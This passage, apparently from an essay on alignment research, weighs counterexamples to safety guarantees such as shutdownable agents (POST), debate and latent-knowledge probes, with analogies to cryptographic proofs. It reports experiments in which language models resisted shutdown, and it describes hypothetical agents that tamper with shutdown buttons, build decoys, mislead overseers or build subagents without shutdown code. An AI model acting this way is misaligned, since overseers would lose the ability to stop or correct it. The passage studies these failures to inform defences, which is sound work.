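Together, these results come close to a class-wide counterexample. They suggest that any useful agent that meets the conditions will often tamper with its shutdown button. They would rule out a useful agent that leaves the button alone only if every useful agent had to meet all the conditions, which Thornley didn't claim. He presented the theorems as a list of places to look for a solution. For each condition, he asked whether developers could train a useful agent that violates it and whether violating it would keep the agent shutdownable. In 2024, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

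Some conditions are poor candidates to give up. An agent that didn't think even one step ahead would hardly be useful. Utility indifference violates the condition that preferences don't depend on what other options are available, but it has the problems that Soares and colleagues found.

Developers could also train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts that they could rely on this. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn only not to block it, and might later make a decoy button or mislead the people in charge. Even a general dislike of tampering might be too weak when the agent has an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either possibility.

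Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this gives too little weight to what happens when people ask an agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system might generally prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down once people ask it to, either because it takes the request as a sign of danger or because it cares about respecting their wishes. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes is not indifferent between obeying a request and tampering with the button, so the first theorem doesn't apply to it.

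Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that they would soon be shut down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

Thorstad's objection is local, since he challenges a premise of the argument that shutdown is hard but doesn't show that capable AI systems will comply with shutdown requests. He is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that an AI system would ignore an urgent request to stop before a catastrophe. But an agent that treats requests as evidence is like the robot in the off-switch game, which ignores the button if its programmers have made a sign error. Thornley wants a safeguard in case the agent doesn't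 care enough about human wishes, so he can't assume that it does.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops the completeness assumption instead. He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A over B, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. For this person, having no preference between two flavours doesn't mean ranking them equally, so the first step of the proof above fails.

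Thornley proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). Such an agent prefers some trajectories to others that end at the same time, but has no preference between trajectories that end at different times, however much more it would achieve in one of them.

Suppose an agent has learned to care only about making paperclips and notices that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it loses one paperclip, but the shutdown is much more likely to come later.

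| | Chance if it allows shutdown | Paperclips | Chance if it resists | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early shutdown | 90% | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| Late shutdown | 10% | 3 | 90% | 2 |

Allowing shutdown produces 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips on average, and resisting produces 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an ordinary paperclip maximiser resists. An agent with POST compares the options separately for each shutdown time. If shutdown comes early, allowing it gives 1 paperclip instead of 0, and if shutdown comes late, allowing it gives 3 instead of 2. The agent therefore always allows shutdown, even though it has the wrong goal.

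Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between lives of different lengths would not end up resisting shutdown at random, because real agents hardly ever choose a length outright. Both options in the table leave some chance of each shutdown time. In his view, a competent agent never gives any length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could then change its mind.

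The argument also needs the agent to satisfy *Neutrality*, Thornley's term for never giving anything up to shift probability between different lengths. If you have no preference between the flavours on a wheel that decides which free ice cream you get, you wouldn't pay the seller a dollar to make the wheel favour one of them. Thornley expects competent agents to behave the same way, and resisting shutdown in the example amounts to giving up a paperclip to bias the wheel.

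Thornley then proves that a neutral agent never resists shutdown when resisting would leave it worse off. The proof requires that for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for every possible length and better for at least one. If resisting left the agent equally well off at every length, both rows of the table would be ties and the result would not apply.

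### Training agents to be neutral

Ordinary training tends to produce an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation, so Thornley and his colleagues changed the reward to *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). The agent goes through the same environment many times, and the more often it has chosen a trajectory length, the less it earns for choosing that length again. It can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths and has to choose at random.

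Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, tested DReST on small agents that collect coins in gridworlds. In one gridworld, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it walks over a button that delays shutdown by one step. It can reach a coin worth 2 without the delay and a coin worth 4 with it. Cullen and colleagues scored *usefulness* as the share of available coins the agent collected, given how long it chose to run. They scored *neutrality* by how randomly it chose that length, with a maximum of 1 for an even split between two lengths.

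They trained agents with two standard algorithms for 100 million steps. In new gridworlds, the agents scored 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. To the researchers' surprise, these agents were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, although the ordinary agents had been more useful in the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random made the DReST agents less likely to overfit.

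They also fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad option for each of two run lengths, short and long. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, the probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5% to 48.7% for Qwen and from 78.9% to 50.2% for Llama, and both models almost never chose the bad options.

A harder test used choices like the paperclip example, which had not been part of training. The models could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score for each possible length. This always raised their expected score, so a model that maximised expected score would do it.

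| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This is a large change in the right direction, and it suggests that the training did more than make the models choose at random. But Neutrality requires that an agent *never* give up anything to influence its shutdown, and these models still gave that option a probability of 23% to 30%. Since their choices had satisfied POST almost perfectly on the simpler prompts, either POST didn't carry over to the new kind of choice, or the models lacked one of the other properties Thornley expects competent agents to have. In the second case, the result is a local counterexample to his claim that training will provide that property, though he could reply that such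 small models aren't competent enough to test the claim.

Llama also learned something slightly different from Neutrality. It tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score for every length. Cullen and colleagues plan to test larger agents in more realistic environments. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method for turning recorded runs of AI agents into shutdown tests.

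### Will the preferences last?

An agent with incomplete preferences may lose out in a series of trades. Someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between either of them and pistachio, might swap the mint with chocolate chips for pistachio and then the pistachio for plain mint, ending up with something worse than they started with. A capable agent might foresee such losses and complete its preferences to avoid them, and Thornley's theorems would then apply to it again.

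Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the losses by making a plan and sticking to it. It can refuse plain mint later if it has already given up mint with chocolate chips. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because it lets past choices affect present preferences. Thornley answers that the behavior need not be rational, as long as developers can train an agent to do it. This seems right, but the training must then also teach the agent to stick to plans. The objection is local as it stands, because it removes one reason for expecting POST to last without showing that a trained agent would abandon POST.

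Another local objection is that training an agent to satisfy POST reliably may be as hard as aligning it with human preferences, which would make POST useless as a safeguard. Thornley expects training for POST to be easier, since POST is a simple condition and developers can see how long a run lasted, whereas human preferences are complicated. Cullen and colleagues have not yet compared POST with the alternatives.

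### Will the agent still be useful?

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents worse at their work. In his version of the gridworld, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while an agent trained with DReST presses it only about half the time. Adding coins that the agent can reach only in a long run can make the loss arbitrarily large. Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who doesn't pay their taxes because they will be better off not having paid, whether or not they go to jail, and who forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

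Thornley anticipated the charge that the agent reasons badly. The tax dodger makes a mistake because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. An agent with POST has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so by its own standards it isn't making a mistake. This answers that charge, but it doesn't help an owner who wanted more coins.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. An agent that maximised the total number of coins would have to prefer longer runs, and so might resist shutdown. The agent in Thorstad's gridworld collects everything it can in the time it has chosen, so the gridworld is not a counterexample under their measure. If competence means collecting as many coins as possible overall, the gridworld is a global counterexample to the third requirement of the shutdown problem. Some loss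 of total coins is deliberate, because the design is meant to stop agents from extending their own runs to get more done. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, and Cullen and colleagues say they still have to test this.

### Agents that build other agents

POST doesn't remove the problem that Soares and colleagues found with building subagents. In the discussion accompanying *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that POST alone guarantees nothing about subagents. The agent would build one if doing so looked good enough for every possible trajectory length.

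The defender offers two reasons not to worry too much. First, the easiest way for an AI system to make another capable agent is to copy itself, and the copy would also be neutral. Making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require training, and the first agent would face its own problem of getting the new one to do what it wants. Second, a neutral agent won't give anything up to avoid an early shutdown by hiding what it is building, so people would probably notice.

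These replies are reasonable for a subagent as capable as the original, but a program that controls building machinery doesn't have to be a copy of anything, and leaving out the shutdown code takes no training. The machinery is therefore also a possible global counterexample to POST for anyone who includes subagents in the guarantee, as Soares and colleagues did. Thornley's three requirements don't mention subagents, but he isn't redefining the problem to avoid this case, since he had said openly that he was aiming for less than Soares and colleagues. A developer who relies on his narrower guarantee still needs another way to stop the machines.

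## How to tell a broken step from a failed guarantee

Critics found something wrong in all six cases, but not always the same sort of thing, and some repairs cost much more than others.

| Scheme | Guarantee | Step that failed | Did anyone show the bad outcome? | Repair | Cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True claims win and false ones lose | An honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument | Yes, in debates between people | One debater estimates where the flaw is instead of finding it | Honest answers need stable arguments |
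| Off-switch game | An uncertain robot that shares a rational human's goal lets the human switch it off | No stated step; the hidden premise is that the human knows the action's value | The assistant bypasses its user, but the user gains by it | The human must know everything relevant that the assistant knows | No cover for assistants that know more than their users |
| Attainable utility preservation (AUP) | A penalised agent does not gain dangerous power | A small penalty means a small gain in power | Yes, on paper, in gridworlds | New baselines and a new formula | Old side effects return, and the loophole remains |
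| Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) | The reporter gives the predictor's knowledge in every consistent case | Training favours the honest reporter | Only in imagined worlds | Better labels, then penalties on the reporter | Each proposal still needs some further assumption |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | A probe with a low loss gives the model's knowledge | Few features other than truth pass the consistency test | Yes, in real models | Labels must also predict one another | Truth must be the concept most salient to the model |
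| Shutdownable agents | A useful agent never interferes with its shutdown button | An agent that won't pay to change the chance of a press has no reason to tamper | Yes, on paper | Preferences only between lives of the same length (POST) | Less work done overall, and no cover for machines the agent builds |

Five questions help to sort such cases, though each can mislead. Does the counterexample reach the outcome that the guarantee rules out? Does it still do so after someone replaces the faulty step? Would every other scheme with the same aim fail in the same way? If the proposer repairs the guarantee by adding a condition, can anyone check that the condition holds? Does the repaired guarantee still cover the situations people were worried about?

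### Does the example reach the bad outcome?

Farquhar and colleagues' theorems about CCS showed only that a step was broken, because training might never have produced the misleading probes they proved possible. In the experiment with "banana" and "shed", training did produce misleading probes, so the guarantee itself failed.

You can't tell whether a conclusion fails by counting the steps that fail. Cauchy's proof that a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces equals 2 has three steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a cube with a square tunnel drilled through it, which has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, two of them ring-shaped. If you cut out a side face, the rest won't stretch flat, and a line from the inner edge of a ring to its outer edge doesn't divide the ring. Two of the three steps therefore fail for this cube, but 16 − 24 + 10 is still 2.

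The question is misleading when the guarantee is about one outcome but people fear another. For example, the assistant in the file-deleting game bypasses its user, but only when this is better for the user on average. Someone who feared harm rather than disobedience could say the example never reaches the bad outcome. It helps to agree on what counts as failure before looking for counterexamples.

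### Does it survive when someone replaces the step?

The operator's reckless action scores high enough to be in the quantilizer's top tenth, but it is no longer an objection once the proposer argues from probabilities instead of claiming that high-scoring actions are typical. Armstrong's second robot is much harder to answer, because the counterexample still worked after Turner's revisions of the formula.

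A scheme can also remove a counterexample while the underlying problem reappears elsewhere. Prover-estimator debate removes one counterexample, because Alice no longer gains from her bogus argument about RSA-2048. But an honest proof in which every step matters now also earns almost no reward, so Barnes's original objection still applies.

Demski suggests a related clue in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. If the Breaker answers an informal plan with a fiddly technical objection, he takes that as a good sign, because a Breaker who thought the whole plan doomed should have produced a case that showed it. He adds in a footnote that a Breaker may have a vague sense that the plan is doomed and still find only technical flaws. Those objections are useful even if the feeling is wrong. If it is right, the Breaker can at least eliminate one version after another, which Demski calls a fine type of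 progress, even if slow. For a long time, though, an outside observer can't tell whether the feeling is right, since either way they see a string of small objections and repairs.

### Do all such schemes share the weakness?

The human simulator threatens every scheme that relies on better labels. Demski argues, about training in general, that any feedback that fits the behaviour people want also fits a system that models the feedback process and aims for good marks. He thinks a robust plan has to rule out such a system. One published proposal lets people judge hypothetical situations, so that they can mark down tampering before it happens. Demski considers this significant headway, but the system might then try to manipulate those judges.

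A weakness may look universal only because nobody has found a way to do without the feature that causes it. Thornley's theorems seemed to leave little room for a useful agent that doesn't try to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. He then proposed designing agents with incomplete preferences. This proposal, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), may not work, but it shows that the theorems ruled out fewer designs than they seemed to.

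### Can anyone check the added condition?

CCS would work if truth were the most prominent feature of the data, but this condition fails the test. At the extreme, a condition just restates the guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that Lakatos's method of adding conditions could end in the claim that V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra for which V − E + F = 2. The condition for CCS comes close to this if we can only find out which feature is most prominent by running the probe and checking its answers.

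The stability that prover-estimator debate requires is also hard to check, but the consequence is milder because the developer may get no useful answer, whereas a user of CCS gets a wrong answer that looks right. So a condition that nobody can check is a serious defect only when it can fail unnoticed and someone is harmed as a result.

### Does the repaired guarantee still cover the cases people wanted?

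Carey's example of a sign error settles this question for the off-switch game. The guarantee holds for correctly programmed robots, but people want an off switch largely in case somebody has programmed the robot incorrectly.

A guarantee that covers less than people hoped can still be useful. POST doesn't stop an agent from building machines that ignore the button. But a developer who has some other way to stop the machines may want an agent that leaves its own button alone. It is therefore better to judge a set of safeguards as a whole than to judge each one separately.

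### Two encryption schemes with flawed proofs

Cryptographers define failure precisely, so when a scheme's security proof turns out to be wrong, they can often determine whether the scheme itself is insecure. Two widely used encryption schemes had flawed proofs, but only one of them was insecure.

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced OAEP in 1994 as a way to build an encryption scheme from a *trapdoor permutation*, a scrambling function that anyone can apply but only the holder of a secret key can reverse. The version that uses RSA became an industry standard. The guarantee was that OAEP, built on any trapdoor permutation that is hard to reverse, would withstand an attacker who can get every ciphertext decrypted except the one they are trying to read.

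Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), pointed out that nobody had proved this. To encrypt a message x, the sender picks a random string r and computes

s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by zeros)

t = H(s) ⊕ r

ciphertext = f(s, t).

G and H are hash functions, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit so that combining with the same string twice restores the original. The recipient reverses f, works back to x, and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing. The original proof was meant to show that decryptions don't help the attacker because a simulator without the key could supply them using only the values the attacker had fed into G and H.

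Shoup imagined an attacker who alters some of the message bits in s to get s′, and replaces t with t ⊕ H(s) ⊕ H(s′). The new pair contains the same r, so G(r) cancels out and the recipient decrypts a slightly altered x, from which the attacker can work out x. Only the sender fed r into G, so the simulator has no record of r and can't supply the decryption. The proof therefore fails.

This attacker must be able to reverse f, so it isn't a real threat. Shoup also showed that OAEP would be insecure with any permutation that had a certain extra property, though he couldn't show that such permutations exist. He then proved that no argument of the usual kind, which treats the attacker and the permutation as black boxes, could fill the gap in the proof.

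None of this broke RSA-OAEP. Shoup sketched a proof for one version of RSA, using algebraic facts that don't hold for trapdoor permutations in general. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues covered the remaining versions in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*. They assumed that an attacker can't recover even s from f(s, t), which is a stronger assumption in general but equivalent for RSA. They called it "totally misleading" to conclude from Shoup's work that OAEP is insecure. Shoup wrote that RSA-OAEP was secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design".

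The new proof gives weaker assurance than it may seem to. It turns a successful attack on OAEP into a method for attacking RSA, but that method may have to compute f once for every pair of values fed into G and H. If the attacker fed 2⁵⁰ values into each, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ computations, so the proof rules out the attack only if RSA can withstand that much computation. Boldyreva's *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* (2009) notes that the guaranteed security is not very high for practical parameters. Programmers kept the scheme anyway. A comment in the source code of OpenSSL, an encryption library, mentions the problems with the old proof and refers readers to the new one (copy hosted by the standards body ETSI).

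OCB2, which dates from about 2004, encrypts a message and also lets the recipient detect forgeries. It became part of an international standard in 2009. Its proof relied on a component that is secure only when used within certain limits, which OCB2 sometimes exceeded. Two researchers noticed this while rereading the proof for educational purposes. They believed the scheme was secure and tried several times to repair the proof before realising that an attacker who obtained the encryption of one suitable message could forge another. Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, checked the attacks against reference code and reported that the attacks didn't break the privacy of messages. Within three weeks, other researchers had broken privacy too. In a combined paper, Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) described attacks that forge messages almost at will and recover full plaintexts,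 along with provably secure repairs. The attacks don't work on the related schemes OCB1 and OCB3.

A flawed proof is therefore poor evidence that a scheme is broken, and the apparent size of the flaw doesn't help much. The gap in OCB2's proof looked tiny, but the scheme was broken. Standard methods could never have closed the gap in OAEP's proof, yet RSA-OAEP turned out to be sound. People learned which scheme was sound only by trying both to repair the proof and to turn the gap into an attack. OCB2 also shows that conditions anyone can check may go unchecked for years. Its designer had published the details, but about fourteen years passed before somebody checked them.

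Alignment researchers can seldom try the attack, because nobody has reference code for a system much more capable than people. Christiano argues in *My research methodology* that cryptography was once in a similar position. Its early researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. He thinks alignment researchers are also still trying to find a precise problem. Until they have one, many of their disputes will remain unresolved, as the dispute over OAEP was before anyone had re-proved its security.

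### Why a local counterexample can forbid reliance

People trusted both RSA-OAEP and OCB2 without a valid proof. They were lucky that RSA-OAEP turned out to be secure, but OCB2 did not, and they could not have known either outcome in advance.

Suppose a developer thinks a scheme has a 60% chance of being safe without any argument for it, and a sound argument would raise this to 99%. A local counterexample to the argument returns the estimate to about 60%. It gives no reason to think the scheme is unsafe, and researchers may well decide that the scheme deserves years of work. But nobody should switch on a dangerous system with a 60% chance of being safe, so anyone who wants to use the scheme has to find a new argument first.

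The loss is smaller if other arguments are available. Demski suggests measuring a plan's safety margin by how many confident assumptions can fail with at least one argument still holding. If three arguments each rely on a different pair of three assumptions, one argument still holds when any one assumption fails, so the margin is 1. A single argument has a margin of 0, and Demski says researchers would love to have even that. He warns that people can easily inflate the number by counting arguments that wouldn't convince them individually.

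### Guarantees about probability

Some guarantees allow rare failures. If a developer promises that at most 1% of runs will fail, one failure in a hundred runs doesn't refute the promise, because a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred runs. Five failures in a hundred would be strong evidence against the promise, since the same system would fail five or more times in only about one in 300 such tests.

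Many guarantees combine a claim about averages with a claim about every possible opponent. For example, the prover-estimator theorem limits the *average* score of a dishonest Alice for *every* strategy she might use. She can get lucky in one debate without contradicting the theorem, but a single strategy with too high an average would refute it. Cryptographers define security the same way, so one efficient attack that usually succeeds was enough to break OCB2.

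Hypothetical failures provide no runs to count, so people have to judge how plausible an example is. Demski notes that an example can be improbable in itself and still suggest many others. If a critic describes a disaster with a one in 10,000 chance, a developer who can accept a total risk of 1% might ignore it. But if the critic could easily describe 500 such disasters, no two of which could happen together, the total risk is 5%.

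### Turner and Demski on speculative dangers

Turner complained that players of the Builder and Breaker game don't weigh examples in this way. In the discussion of *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he described an AI system that has learned from a large body of data and now receives rewards for approaching a diamond. The Breaker objects that the system may come to model the process that hands out rewards, and aim for rewards instead of the diamond. Turner conjectured that a system at this stage would not be modelling its own training in detail. If the first rewards strengthened its concept of a diamond, acting on that concept would keep earning rewards, and the system might never develop a tendency to aim for reward itself. He accepted that he could be wrong, but he objected that players conclude that ordinary reward training won't work when they could ask which settings would make the danger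 real. After a few such conclusions, he thought, they have ruled out the most promising solutions by assumption.

Demski replied that he thinks of the game as a search. A counterexample lowers the estimated value of one region, and players who get stuck elsewhere can come back and examine it in more detail. A Builder can also answer the Breaker with the sort of argument Turner had given. Turner conceded that he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, not the ideal version.

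Demski and Turner still disagreed about the diamond. Demski suspected that a large enough network contains, by chance, some part that already aims for reward, so training has to select against it. Turner objected that people could say this about any way of scoring a system, even a hypothetical perfect one. Someone answered that this might be the cleanest explanation of why alignment is so hard, but Turner thought the argument was bogus. An objection that would defeat even a perfect training score needs independent support, because it could reflect either a deep fact about training or a mistake about how training works.

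Turner also said that people choosing a scheme to use tomorrow should count every danger at its present probability, whereas people deciding what to study can take into account that experiments could reduce their uncertainty. This agrees with what OAEP and OCB2 suggest about local counterexamples, and Demski didn't really dispute it. Turner and Demski therefore disagree less about counterexamples than about how far results from present systems apply to much more capable ones, and Demski remained doubtful about that.

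### Plans that miss the hard part

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, objects instead that many alignment plans miss the hard part of the problem. If he is right, a plan could survive every objection to its details and still be of little use. Lakatos's categories don't capture this kind of failure, because a theorem about the wrong thing may have no counterexamples.

Christiano's method is to make many quick attempts on paper, hoping they will uncover the hard part of the problem. In *My research methodology*, he estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story. If the search failed, he expected to have found some simple situations in which misalignment looks inevitable, which would also show other researchers where the difficulty lies.

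The comments on Christiano's post turned into an argument about the burden of proof. He had written that an AI system deliberately deceiving people and resisting correction would be an extreme and somewhat strange failure, and he felt that it should be avoidable whatever the facts about neural networks are. Yudkowsky answered that this failure is the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that nobody can yet describe concretely how to write code that avoids it. Another commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet anyone could make money by betting that real bridges will stay up. The reply was that this bet relies on someone being able to sketch a bridge that wouldn't fall.

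That response seems right about trust. Engineers can presume that a new bridge will stand because so many others do, and alignment researchers have no such record. The response counts against relying on a plan just because nobody has refuted it yet, but it doesn't show that Christiano's method is a bad way to look for the first design. Christiano hopes at best for convincing arguments, not a proof of safety, and for some years in which people try and fail to find a plausible failure story. OCB2 survived a somewhat similar test for about fourteen years before anyone found an attack on it.

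### Judging a series of repairs

Lakatos later turned from mathematics to science and asked when it is reasonable to keep patching a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought scientists work in *research programmes*. Each has a hard core of ideas that its supporters won't give up and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. He considered this legitimate. A programme is *progressive* if the adjustments lead to new and surprising predictions and some of them come true, as when Halley's comet returned on the schedule that Halley had calculated from Newton's theory. It is *degenerating* if they lead to no new predictions, or only to false ones.

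AUP fits this description well, with Turner's idea as the hard core and his formulas as the belt. It began as a progressive programme. Turner and colleagues expected random auxiliary goals to protect things the agent had never been told about, and in their gridworlds this worked. The later formulas achieved much less because they addressed particular objections without stopping Armstrong's second robot.

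POST looks progressive so far. Thornley's theory implies that agents with no preference between short and long runs will also stop giving things up to influence their shutdown. In Cullen and colleagues' language models, that tendency fell by about half without any training on such choices. This only partly confirms the prediction, but the prediction could easily have failed. Debate is harder to classify. The prover-estimator protocol led to new theorems and to the testable claim that many useful questions have stable arguments, but there is little evidence about that claim yet.

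Lakatos's standard is better for deciding what to work on than for deciding what to trust. He insisted that degenerating programmes can recover, and it can take a very long time to answer an apparent refutation. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly as the Earth moves, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published. Researchers can be that patient with an idea, but a developer about to use a scheme can't, and even a progressive programme may not yet have produced a scheme that is safe to use.

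### Failures that several techniques share

Developers might manage without a reliable guarantee by combining several imperfect safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this depends on whether the safeguards fail together. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, but it is 10% if they fail in exactly the same circumstances.

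Partial overlap in failures is nearly as bad. Suppose a condition that defeats all ten techniques has a 5% chance of occurring, and each technique's other failures are independent. The combined risk is then about 5%, and an eleventh technique with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in capability, collusion between AI systems, and systems that pretend to be aligned. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and training strong models on weaker supervision shared almost all their weaknesses. Debate was less similar to the others. They judged that debate could expose a system that was only pretending to be aligned, but that it could fail if the debaters colluded or if a task's results were as hard to judge as to produce. They suggested combining debate with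 methods that detect and change a model's internal representations, which have mostly different weaknesses.

Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory. Their verdict on pretence seems too favourable to debate, since they base it on the doubly-efficient protocol even though that protocol limits the length of arguments. They leave POST for future work but consider it worth keeping as a fallback in case AI systems turn out to resist shutdown.

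Their approach gives another reason to care whether a counterexample depends on one version of a scheme or on something many schemes share. The human simulator threatens ELK directly. A CCS probe that follows Alice's opinion of a film fails in much the same way, and a debate in front of human judges can go wrong when the judges share a bias. A developer who combined these three schemes would therefore be less safe than their separate failure rates suggest. If developers can measure the length and results of a run directly, training for POST doesn't need anyone to judge whether an answer is true. It could then add more protection than a fourth scheme that relies on such judgments.
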